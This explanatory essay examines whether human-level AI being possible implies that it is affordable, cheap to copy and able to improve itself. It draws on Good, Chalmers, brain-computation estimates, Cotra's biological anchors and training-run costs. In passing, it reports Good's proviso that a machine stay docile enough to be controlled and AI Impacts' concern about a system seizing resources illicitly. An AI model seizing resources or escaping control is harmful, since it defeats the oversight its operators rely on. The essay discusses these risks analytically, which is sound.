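# Does being able to build human-level AI mean it is practical to build, cheap to copy and able to improve its own design?

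## What the question asks, and why one ability does not imply the others

Human-level AI is an artificial intelligence system that can do the intellectual work an average person can do. Since the 1960s computer scientists and philosophers have argued about whether people could build such a system, and about what would happen next if they did. Many forecasts, hopeful and fearful alike, rest on a picture in which the first human-level system soon becomes a cheap one, then a great many identical ones, then something much cleverer than its makers. That picture contains four separate claims:

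1. Human-level AI is possible.
2. People can build it at a cost they can bear.
3. Whoever has one such system can make more of them at low cost.
4. The system can improve its own design.

None of these follows from the one above it by logic alone. A machine might match a person at every intellectual task but use a whole country's electricity to do so. It would prove that human-level AI is possible, but hardly anyone could afford to run it. Even if one machine were affordable, its abilities might lie in its physical structure, and the factory that made it might be able to make only one. A second machine would then need a second factory, and the thousandth would cost as much as the first.

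People themselves show that a human-level mind can be commonplace and still unable to redesign itself. Parents everywhere produce new human-level minds at a cost that ordinary households bear, and nobody has yet redesigned a human brain. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls biological reproduction the standard method of creating human-level intelligence, and remarks that getting better at it would not turn the babies into geniuses. (The example is a loose one, since a child is not a copy of anybody and spends some twenty years learning what its parents already know.)

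Self-improvement also may not require human-level ability. Chalmers points out that a system well below human level might in principle improve itself, or design better successors, until it reached human level, though he finds it far from obvious that such systems exist.

Any link between these claims depends on facts about the particular technology. Anyone who infers cheap copies from an expensive first system is assuming that most of the expense occurs only once. Anyone who infers self-improvement is assuming that the system is good at AI design, which the definition of human-level AI does not guarantee, because the average person cannot design an AI system. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), accepts that a system just clever enough to be a general household servant might be of no use in an AI research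 laboratory. Growth would then continue as usual, because human thinking would still set the pace. The essay therefore reserves the term "true artificial general intelligence" for a system that can compete with the best human minds, a definition that already includes part of the claim about self-improvement.

### Three senses of "able to build"

"We can build human-level AI" may mean only that the laws of physics allow it, that someone with unlimited money, energy and materials could do it, or that an actual company or government can do it now at a price it would pay. Aviation and space travel illustrate the differences. Physics allows a ship that carries people to another star, but no engineer knows how to build one. A government that spared no expense could probably maintain a small town on the Moon, though none has chosen to. Airlines can already buy jets at prices they are willing to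 pay.

The research group AI Impacts (2014) asked whether an AI that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year is "human-level". Such a system would cost a hundred thousand times as much as an employee paid $100,000 a year. In *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, Katja Grace (2015) argued that human-level AI at any cost could plausibly arrive years before human-level AI at the price of a human, and that people often imagine the two arriving together because they lack separate terms for them.

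According to AI Impacts, building a human-level machine at any cost matters for how people will respond to human-level AI and for whether a system might seize resources illicitly. The effects on the labour market, very fast economic growth, and a legitimate AI industry that speeds up its own research depend instead on building one at human cost. In practice, then, self-improvement depends on affordability, because an artificial researcher that costs ten billion dollars a year adds little to a laboratory that can hire people instead. An early system might also be much slower than a person, which makes it hard to guess from falling hardware prices how long human-level AI would stay expensive.

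Some well-known forecasts include cost in their definition of human-level AI. In the 2016 and 2022 surveys, experts forecast the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Their dates are therefore for when human-level AI becomes practical to build, which is perhaps years after it first becomes possible.

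Careful arguments can also leave out cost. Chalmers argues that there will be human-level AI within centuries "absent defeaters". He calls anything a defeater if it stops intelligent systems from exercising their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of inclination or deliberate prevention. In a footnote he allows that the line between lacking a capacity and having it in unfavourable circumstances is blurry, and that resource limits could fall on either side. He adds that this will not matter much for his purposes, which is fair because his conclusion assumes there are no defeaters.

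A shortage of money or electricity could count as an unfavourable circumstance or as a lack of capacity. If it is an unfavourable circumstance, "people have the capacity to build human-level AI" stays true even if nobody can ever afford to build it. If it is a lack of capacity, the claim is true only if people can afford to build it, which has to be shown. Anyone who starts an argument with the first reading and ends with the second has assumed affordability without showing it.

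### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The classic argument that runs the claims together comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It takes him only a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
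3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Chalmers explains how the third step leads to the fourth. A machine that is better than any human at designing machines can design one more intelligent than the best that humans can design. If humans designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. Its successor can do the same, and so on, as long as each machine uses this ability.

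The argument depends heavily on that last condition, because someone has to pay for each new generation of machines and build it. Moving from "could design" to "there would be" assumes that the cost is affordable every time. It also assumes that extra design skill keeps producing better designs, without diminishing returns.

The role of copying is less obvious. Good compares his machine with any one person, but it takes a large organisation to build a modern AI system. A machine better than any individual engineer might still get less done than all of them together, and the obvious remedy is to run many machines. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff discussed this possibility in 1985, and Chalmers calls the resulting rapid growth in the number of artificial AI researchers a "population explosion".

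The argument also starts above human level, so it needs a reason to think that engineers who could build a machine with ordinary human intelligence could also build an ultraintelligent one. Good gave his in reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in making a machine as clever as a man, because people already have an easier way of producing human brains. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary human abilities would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost".

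Good gave no calculation for the factor of two, but his earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), gives some idea of the thinking behind it. In that essay, he says that the main problem is to make a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, and a "baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more than that. Good considered that brains above a certain size might become unmanageable, as firms and countries can, which would explain why people are not much cleverer than they are. He favored an anatomical explanation, that the human head may be about as large as it can get without making people top-heavy. Machines don't have this constraint, which is a reason to doubt that human intelligence is a natural ceiling, but a much weaker reason to think that going beyond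 it would be cheap.

The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good suggested, half jokingly, that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, though he warned that "the sign is uncertain" because the human race might become redundant. He guessed that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He doubted that anyone would put up more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, and thought even this might be hard to raise without building the machine first.

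Good valued the machine at nearly three million times its cost, but the likely funds fell short of that cost by a factor of about 350, at the exchange rate of the time ($2.80 to the pound). On his figures, someone with unlimited resources might have built the machine, but nobody would have paid for it. Good expected the gap to close because he thought that the feats of people and computers working closely together by about 1980 would attract large grants. In the 1962 essay he had guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would appear in 1978, and he now judged it more likely than not that one would appear within the twentieth century. None had appeared by the end of the century.

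That essay also puts the claims in an unexpected order, with self-improvement coming before affordability. Good proposed to educate the first machine, including about how it was built, and then have it design a successor that would be bigger and also far cheaper for what it did. The first machine could be extremely expensive, because self-improvement would bring the price down afterwards. If this is right, only the first step needs a very rich funder.

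Good also worried that a machine might refuse to design its own replacement. He answered that it could improve itself instead, by acquiring new equipment or becoming larger. But a machine can grow this way without finding a better design, as long as someone pays for the equipment.

### The parts of a present-day AI system

Good imagined artificial neurons linked by tiny radio transmitters. Today his question comes up mostly with language models, and a few terms describe how people make and run them.

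A language model is a very long calculation that turns text into more text. Its weights are the numbers that determine what the calculation does, and a large model has many billions of them. Training is the computation that sets the weights, and it is done once per model. The computer tries the model on many examples, adjusting the weights slightly each time to improve the results. Inference is running the trained model to get output, and it takes computation every time. The model reads and writes in tokens, units of about three quarters of a word, so a 600-word page is roughly 800 tokens.

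Engineers measure the work of training and inference in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the Inside Privacy blog's summary of an international scientific review. A computer doing a trillion operations a second would need about three million years to do that many.

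The training recipe is everything that fixes how a model is made:

- the architecture, which is the layout of the calculation;
- the data it learns from;
- the objective, which is the score that training tries to improve;
- the optimiser, which is the rule for nudging the weights;
- a long list of settings.

Around the finished model sits a scaffold, ordinary software that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

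These terms make it possible to apply the four claims to a real system. The cost of building it includes the training run and the research needed to work out how to build it. Copying the model means copying its weights, which are a computer file, but running each copy incurs the cost of inference. "Improving its own design" could mean rewriting its scaffold, altering its weights through further training, or finding a better way to build a successor. Success at one of these does not prove success at the others.

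### Why the question now concerns actual systems

Good and Chalmers were both writing about machines that did not yet exist. At the end of 2026, general-purpose AI systems converse in many languages, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the strongest often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, already described substantial gains in capability and affordability over the previous year, especially in scientific reasoning and autonomous work. It also described how AI developers routinely use AI tools to write training code, design hardware and generate training data. By then, companies had announced data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, which is at least on the scale of the sum Good thought nobody would provide, before adjusting for inflation.

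Whether any of these systems is already human-level depends on how many ordinary human skills the term requires. Grace observed that an AI's skills can develop at different rates, so a machine with the full human set would be far past human level in many of them. Present systems are uneven in this way. The claims about cost, copying and self-improvement can be examined without settling whether these systems are human-level, because developers already pay for training runs, serve many users from copies of one set of weights, and use the models to do part of their research.

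Readers can most easily infer too much about AI's ability to improve its own design. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) divide self-improvement into three claims: AI can assist AI research, better AI can strengthen that assistance, and the research process can become autonomous enough to keep improving itself with little human direction. They consider the first claim demonstrated in particular settings, but warn that evidence for it does not establish the other two.

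## What the human brain and evolution show about possibility and cost

The strongest evidence that human-level AI is possible is that human brains exist and that evolution produced them without a designer. Chalmers builds an argument on each of these facts. They also give some idea of the resources needed, because biologists can measure how much energy a brain uses and roughly guess how much trial and error it took to produce one.

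### The emulation argument

To emulate a brain, in Chalmers's sense, is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. His argument runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If people emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

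A machine here is any complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws, as the parts of a heart do. Chalmers supports the second premise by pointing to progress in biology and computing. He also argues from physics that a computer can simulate the smallest physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that a close enough simulation of them will reproduce any machine. The third premise is nearly true by definition if "intelligence" refers to what a system does.

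Philosophers have raised several objections to the argument. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computer could emulate human thought. Chalmers answers that an AI need not be a conventional computer. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, but he allows that they are physical, so engineers could in principle build a device that uses them too. John Searle and Ned Block argued that an emulation might behave intelligently without having a mind. Even if they are right, it could do a person's intellectual work. Chalmers thinks the most important remaining objection is that something nonphysical affects how the brain behaves. He sees little evidence for this but does not consider the question entirely settled.

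The argument is good evidence that an artificial system can have human-level intelligence, but it doesn't show how much one would cost. The appeal to physics helps little with that question, because more detailed simulations need more computing power.

### How much power and computation a brain uses

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than many laptops use. Over 32 years, that comes to about 5,600 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an average American home uses in six months. Human-level intelligence therefore does not need much energy, at least in living tissue.

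It is harder to say how much computation a brain does, because nobody knows which of its processes matter for thinking. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating it:

- count the brain's signals and estimate the arithmetic needed to model each one;
- take a part of the brain whose job computers can already roughly do, such as the retina, and scale up;
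- use the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set a ceiling;
- work from how much information the brain moves around.

Carlsmith gave most weight to an estimate based on counting the signals passed between neurons. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons, and on average each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. If modelling each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, modelling them all takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain's performance, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. He warned that the science is far from settled, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

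Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip announced in 2024, does about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at the low precision that AI uses, and draws about 1,000 watts. By Carlsmith's central estimate, one B200 does twice as much computation as a brain and uses fifty times the power. If matching a brain takes 10^17 operations per second, it would require fifty chips and 50 kilowatts. If it takes 10^21, it would require half a million chips and 500 megawatts, about half the output of a large nuclear reactor. In 2020 Carlsmith compared the brain with Nvidia's V100, which did about 10^14 FLOP per second and cost about $10,000.

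So raw speed is probably not the obstacle, but a computer also needs enough memory and the right software. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the synapses in his brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith stresses that the right software may be very hard to create.

Physics leaves a great deal of room to bring the power down. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy that a computer must spend to erase one bit of information. A bit of memory can be in either of two states, and erasing it forces it into one of them. This lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must take up at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is their temperature. At body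 temperature, 310 kelvin, this is:

(1.38 × 10^-23) × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules

A brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each operation needed to imitate the brain corresponds to at least one erased bit, imitating it would require at most about that many FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed limits of this kind, though he does not consider the method conclusive.

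The B200 uses about 5 × 10^-13 joules per operation, roughly 170 million times the Landauer limit for one bit. This ratio overstates the gap, since multiplying two numbers on ordinary hardware erases many bits. If it erases a thousand bits, the chip still uses about 170,000 times the minimum energy. Engineers may never close the gap completely, because fast and reliable switching takes much more than the minimum. But no law of physics requires a computer to use more power than a brain for the same work.

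### Why detailed emulation is so expensive

Copying a brain in software is much more demanding than matching its performance. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford estimated the computation needed to emulate a human brain in real time at different levels of detail. The last column below gives the number of B200 chips that would match some of these estimates, based on speed alone.

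| What the simulation follows | Number of pieces | FLOP per second | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^8 groups, 10^13 connections | 10^15 | half of one |
| Single neurons and their spikes | 10^11 neurons, 10^15 connections | 10^18 | 500 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10^15 compartments | 10^22 | 5 million |
| Chemicals of the cell's metabolism | 10^16 compartments, 100 chemicals in each | 10^25 | 5 billion |
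| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^43 | 5 × 10^27 |

The computing power needed rises so steeply because it is the number of pieces in the model, multiplied by the operations each piece needs per step and the number of steps per second. A more detailed model has more pieces and usually more steps per second. The electrical model needs 10^15 compartments × 10^3 operations × 10^4 steps, or 10^22 operations per second. A model of single molecules needs 10^25 × 10^3 × 10^15, or 10^43.

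Nobody knows which level of detail in the table an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom expected human brain emulation to be possible before the middle of this century if the electrical level is enough. For that level, they calculated that a million dollars would buy enough processing power by 2033 if supercomputers kept improving at their usual rate, or by 2068 on the slower trend for ordinary computers. For an emulation that models single molecules, the dates were 2111 and 2201.

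The bottom row shows that Chalmers's appeal to physics proves little about whether emulation is practical. Even a computer that worked exactly at the Landauer limit and erased only one bit per operation would need 3 × 10^22 watts to perform 10^43 operations per second. That is more than 100,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A simulation that fine may be possible in principle, but no ordinary power supply could run it. Emulation can be practical only if a much coarser model can capture how the brain works.

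Brain emulation has so far reached the fruit fly. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems demonstrated a software replica of a fly's 139,255 neurons and roughly fifty million synapses, connected to a simulated body, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). In this simple model, each neuron keeps a total of incoming signals, which gradually decays, and fires when the total is high enough. The simulated fly walks and grooms its antennae but cannot form a memory, because the model has no rules for changing its synapses. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons. For the fly, computing power was available long before the biological knowledge. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obvious obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation, but noted that scientists were largely ignorant of how even fairly simple brains are wired.

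### The evolutionary argument and the cost of the search

An engineer who does not want to copy a brain has to find some other design that works. Chalmers's evolutionary argument is meant to show that people can find one:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can produce human-level AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

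The second premise rests on the idea that if evolution could produce intelligence without foresight, people who can plan ahead should be able to do it much faster. Chalmers considers the objections that evolution had supernatural help, needed a history too complicated to repeat, or was extraordinarily lucky. He proposes adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that anyone who believes in such help or luck has to reject the first premise. He claims only that the argument makes an initial case for its conclusion.

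This argument gives too little weight to the possibility that human intelligence evolved by luck. Anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did, even if evolution failed to produce it on nearly every other planet. Human evolution therefore shows that blind search can produce intelligence, but it is little evidence of how long such a search usually takes.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to put a number on the search in a draft report of 2020. She asked how much computation it would take, with the methods of that year, to train a "transformative model". This is a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if people ran many copies of it, which is not quite the same as human-level AI. She used the brain as a guide in six different ways, known as biological anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking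 Bioanchors* gives her middle estimate for each anchor and the weight she put on it:

| Anchor | Middle estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime of learning | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, quick feedback | 10^32 | 15% |
| As many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, slower feedback | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, very slow feedback | 10^37 | 20% |
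| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% allowed for the chance that every anchor was much too low.

The lifetime anchor starts from the amount of computation a human brain does in 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds. At 10^15 FLOP per second, that is 10^24 FLOP. Cotra thought this was far too low for an artificial system, because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, so she raised her middle estimate to 10^28 FLOP.

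For evolution, she assumed that about 10^21 ancestors with nervous systems were alive at any one time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. A few thousand operations per second for each animal, over most of a billion years, add up to about 10^41 FLOP. This counts only the animals' neurons. Rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating a world for the animals to live in, which could take many times more computation. But a search directed at intelligence, which evolution was not, might need far fewer steps.

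The three network anchors differ in how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network improved it. This might be a second's worth if the task is to guess the next word, or years' worth if the task is to run a company. Cotra considered this amount the largest source of uncertainty in her model.

She then estimated when a developer could afford each amount, assuming that computation would get cheaper, methods would improve, and spending on one training run would rise no higher than 1% of the largest country's GDP. She put the chance of a transformative model being affordable at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

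Developers have since tested the bottom of her range. In 2022 Google's PaLM language model took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, more than the simple figure for a human lifetime, and it was plainly not the equal of an adult. The largest runs have since reached about 10^26, and the resulting systems are far more capable. Even if the largest runs of 2026 were a hundred times bigger than that, they would still be thirteen orders of magnitude short of the evolution anchor. (Cotra's figures assume the methods of 2020, so a recent run is worth more than its raw size suggests, but not trillions of times more.)

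It makes sense that training takes far less computation than evolution did. A training program calculates which way to adjust each weight, whereas evolution depends on useful mutations arising by chance. Language models also learn from text that people have written, so they start with much of the knowledge that human brains and cultures have already produced.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) judges that Cotra's premises were impressively correct but her headline date was about twenty years too late. It also notes that Cotra herself had brought the date forward to 2040 by 2022. Her method was much better at showing that the cost of the search was finite and falling than at estimating that cost.

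### Objections from cost and energy

Some critics accept that human-level AI is possible but think it will be too expensive. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, that cost will limit attempts to reproduce human thinking in other materials. People who expect minds in silicon often rely on the principle that any general-purpose computer can run any computation, but Kelly points out that this assumes unlimited memory and time. He argues that the material matters when thinking has to happen in real time, and concludes that only something very like human tissue will produce very human-like thought. He says artificial tissue would be hugely expensive, and the closer it came to real tissue, the more sense it would make to have a baby instead. B. V. Bowden made much the same remark in 1962.

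Kelly may be right about human-*like* thought, which no existing system tests. But human-level AI only has to do the same work as people, and it can do it in an unhuman way. Kelly himself gives the example of flight, which engineers achieved with propellers and fixed wings that no bird has. Language models already do a large amount of intellectual work on ordinary chips, often faster than a person could. His objection is therefore out of date as an argument that such work would be too expensive outside living tissue.

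Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, put numbers on a similar worry. They grant that superintelligence is possible in principle, but argue that on present hardware it would need more energy than civilisation has. Their starting point is the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, whose researchers simulate mouse brain tissue in great biological detail. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours. Scaled up to a human brain, this is 2.7 gigawatts, and the simulation would still run about 30,000 times slower than life. Stiefel and Coggan conclude that the brain is 2.7 × 10^13 times more energy-efficient than computer hardware. (Their figures actually imply about a quarter of that, which makes no difference to the conclusion.) They then multiply:

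energy needed = power of one brain × efficiency gap × number of brains to match × margin of superiority

Assuming 12 watts per brain, a machine that had to outdo eight billion human brains by a margin of three would need about 7.8 × 10^24 watts. A machine that had to outdo only one person by the same margin would need 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

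Stiefel and Coggan's argument depends almost entirely on the efficiency gap. They assume that a machine can match human intelligence only by doing as much computation as the brain, and they estimate that amount from what it would take to simulate the brain's biology. They concede that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but expect this to reduce the computation by a factor of a thousand at most. However, simulating something can take vastly more computation than doing its job. For example, adding two numbers by simulating every electron in a pocket calculator would require a supercomputer.

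If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, a B200 does a brain's worth of computation on about 500 watts, and the efficiency gap is about 40. A machine three times as capable as one person would then need 1.5 kilowatts, about as much as an electric heater. A machine three times as capable as all eight billion people combined would still need ten times America's generating capacity, so that version of the objection still has some force. But it is hard to see why a superintelligence would need to match everyone on Earth at once.

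The same equation also implies that human-level AI, calculated for one brain with no margin, would need about 3 × 10^14 watts, some 270 times American generating capacity. Existing systems already do many of the tasks that human-level AI would have to do, on hardware that runs from ordinary power stations. Stiefel and Coggan would not count this as a refutation, because they exclude "shortcuts" and success in limited domains. But shortcuts are enough if the aim is to get the work done.

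### The claim that learning human behaviour is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) raise a more radical objection in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They present a mathematical proof that no feasible method can learn human-like behaviour from data. If they are right, human-level AI is possible in principle, but nobody could ever build it by machine learning, and existing systems are only "decoys".

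The proof imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and any learning method she likes. She can draw as many examples as she wants, each pairing a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. Her task is to find a program A, no larger than her computer's memory allows, that satisfies:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation *s*, and n measures how complex the situations are. The fraction is the score that random guessing would get. The program only has to beat it by a small margin, ε(n), that does not shrink too quickly as situations get more complex, and she only has to find such a program some of the time. The proof then goes as follows:

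1. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown that a certain puzzle is intractable, meaning that the work grows impossibly fast with the size of the problem. The solver sees examples of inputs and outputs, and knows that either a small, efficient program predicts the outputs perfectly or no small program does appreciably better than chance. The solver has to say which.
2. Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method.
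3. Someone could give it the puzzle's examples as if they were situations and behaviours, and test the resulting program on new examples.
4. If the program beat chance, a perfect program must exist. If it did not, none does. Either way, this would solve the puzzle quickly.
5. Nobody can solve the puzzle quickly, so Dr Ingenia has no fast learning method.

Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the mistake is in the third step. The puzzle's examples can follow almost any pattern, including those produced by a cryptographic code, and a method that learns human behaviour need not be able to learn those. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure that a learner can exploit. A chess player's moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn *everything*,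 which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out things computers can already do. Every step still works if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels on the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images, yet a neural network learned to classify those photographs well in 2012. The same reasoning would even imply that no computer can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

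A defender might try to repair the proof by finding human behaviour that really is unlearnable. For example, people can follow step-by-step procedures, some of which produce outputs that no learner could predict. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and usually need pen and paper to follow such procedures, and that the learner's task may become easier if the data include the written steps. Nobody can learn to predict messages in a code whose key is secret, but that hardly counts against AI. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, not that he has proved it learnable.

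His rebuttal is convincing, and recent experience supports it. Van Rooij and colleagues wrote that the performance of AI systems cannot scale up to situations of human-level complexity. Developers have since scaled it up to long programming jobs in real, untidy software. These successes do not show that the systems behave like people, and the sceptics may still be right about that. But a system can do a person's work without reproducing that person's behaviour and mistakes.

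Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* answers a looser version of the objection, that most interesting problems are so hard that even the best AI could do only slightly better than people. Branwen replies that the theorems behind this claim are usually about exact answers to the worst cases, whereas a useful system needs good answers to ordinary cases. The theorems also leave out the speed and amount of hardware, so two machines subject to the same theorem can differ in speed by orders of magnitude. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities, is a textbook example of an intractable problem, yet programmers have found the exact answer for 85,900 cities. By 2007 they also had a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length.

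## The compute, energy, materials and money needed to train a frontier system

A shortage of money, electricity or hardware might prevent people from building human-level AI, even if no theorem rules it out. Such a system may not exist yet, so the closest guide to its price is what developers pay to train frontier systems, the most capable ones of their time.

### How many operations training takes

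Engineers estimate the computation in a training run with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters (weights) and D is the number of tokens the model learns from. Many large models send each token through only some of their weights, and N counts only those.

The six comes from counting the work that each active weight causes for each token:

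1. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies the weight by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations.
2. To learn from the error, the computer works out how a small change to the weight would have changed the error. That takes another multiplication and addition.
3. It also has to pass the error back to earlier parts of the network, so that their weights can learn too. This takes two more operations.

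The formula leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, such as comparing tokens with one another, which can require a lot of computation when the model works on very long texts. Under the formula, doubling both the size of the model and the amount of training data quadruples the computation, which is why bigger models get expensive so quickly.

Take a model with 5 × 10^11 active parameters and 3 × 10^13 tokens of text. The text comes to about 22 trillion words, which would take a person some 170,000 years to read without a break. Training the model takes:

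6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP

This is just under the 10^26 FLOP that the largest runs probably passed in 2025. Suppose the developer uses Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022 with a top speed of about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. In practice, the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so a reasonable estimate is 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At that rate, the run takes 2.25 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 62 million chip-hours.

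Training the model would take a single chip 7,000 years, but about 26,000 chips could finish in 100 days. In theory the developer could use a tenth as many chips for ten times as long, but competitors would have nearly three years to overtake the model before it was ready. Using ten times as many chips for ten days is also difficult, because the chips have to keep exchanging results, and a larger group spends more of its time waiting.

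### What the run costs in money and energy

Most of the cost is the use of the chips. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars like this:

cost = FLOP ÷ (top speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of the chip's top speed that goes to useful work, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the example run would cost between $94 million and $188 million, or $125 million at $2.

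The estimate depends heavily on utilisation. The example uses about 40%, whereas Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for two Chinese developers, who used a version of the H100 with slower connections. At 15% utilisation and $3 per chip-hour, the same run would cost about $500 million.

Electricity is a small part of the cost. An H100 draws about 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that, to 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Over 62 million chip-hours, this comes to about 88 gigawatt-hours, as much as 8,000 American homes use in a year. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $7 million, which the rental price already includes.

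The run uses about 88 gigawatt-hours, as much energy as 17,000 human brains use in 30 years at about 5 megawatt-hours each. On Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation, this is because the run performs about 95 times as many operations as one brain does in 30 years, and the data centre uses about 175 times as much energy on each operation. For an industrial country, 88 gigawatt-hours is still an ordinary amount of electricity. A large nuclear reactor generates that much in about four days.

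Real runs have been this large or larger. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates that OpenAI trained its GPT-4.5 model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. It estimated the cluster's size partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. Multiplying the low figures together gives a cost of $130 million and the high figures $1.2 billion, though the true values are unlikely to be all low or all high. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the run would have used between 120 and 550 gigawatt-hours.

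Even without adjusting for inflation, the example run costs less than half of what I. J. Good thought in 1965 that anyone would spend on an ultraintelligent machine. If the final training run were the whole cost, hundreds of companies could afford to train a frontier system.

### Why the last run is a small part of the bill

A developer has to find a training recipe before the final training run. Researchers try ideas on small models, then check whether the successful ideas still work on larger ones. They also generate artificial training data, rehearse the final run and train some models that the developer never releases.

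Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on inference. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released, including GPT-4.5. These figures are based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last months of the year. Epoch AI also assumed that OpenAI was spreading its research costs over two years, but the final runs would still be a small share of the $5 billion if that assumption were somewhat wrong.

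Denain and Wu found the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that published their accounts when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Company | Yearly spending on research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

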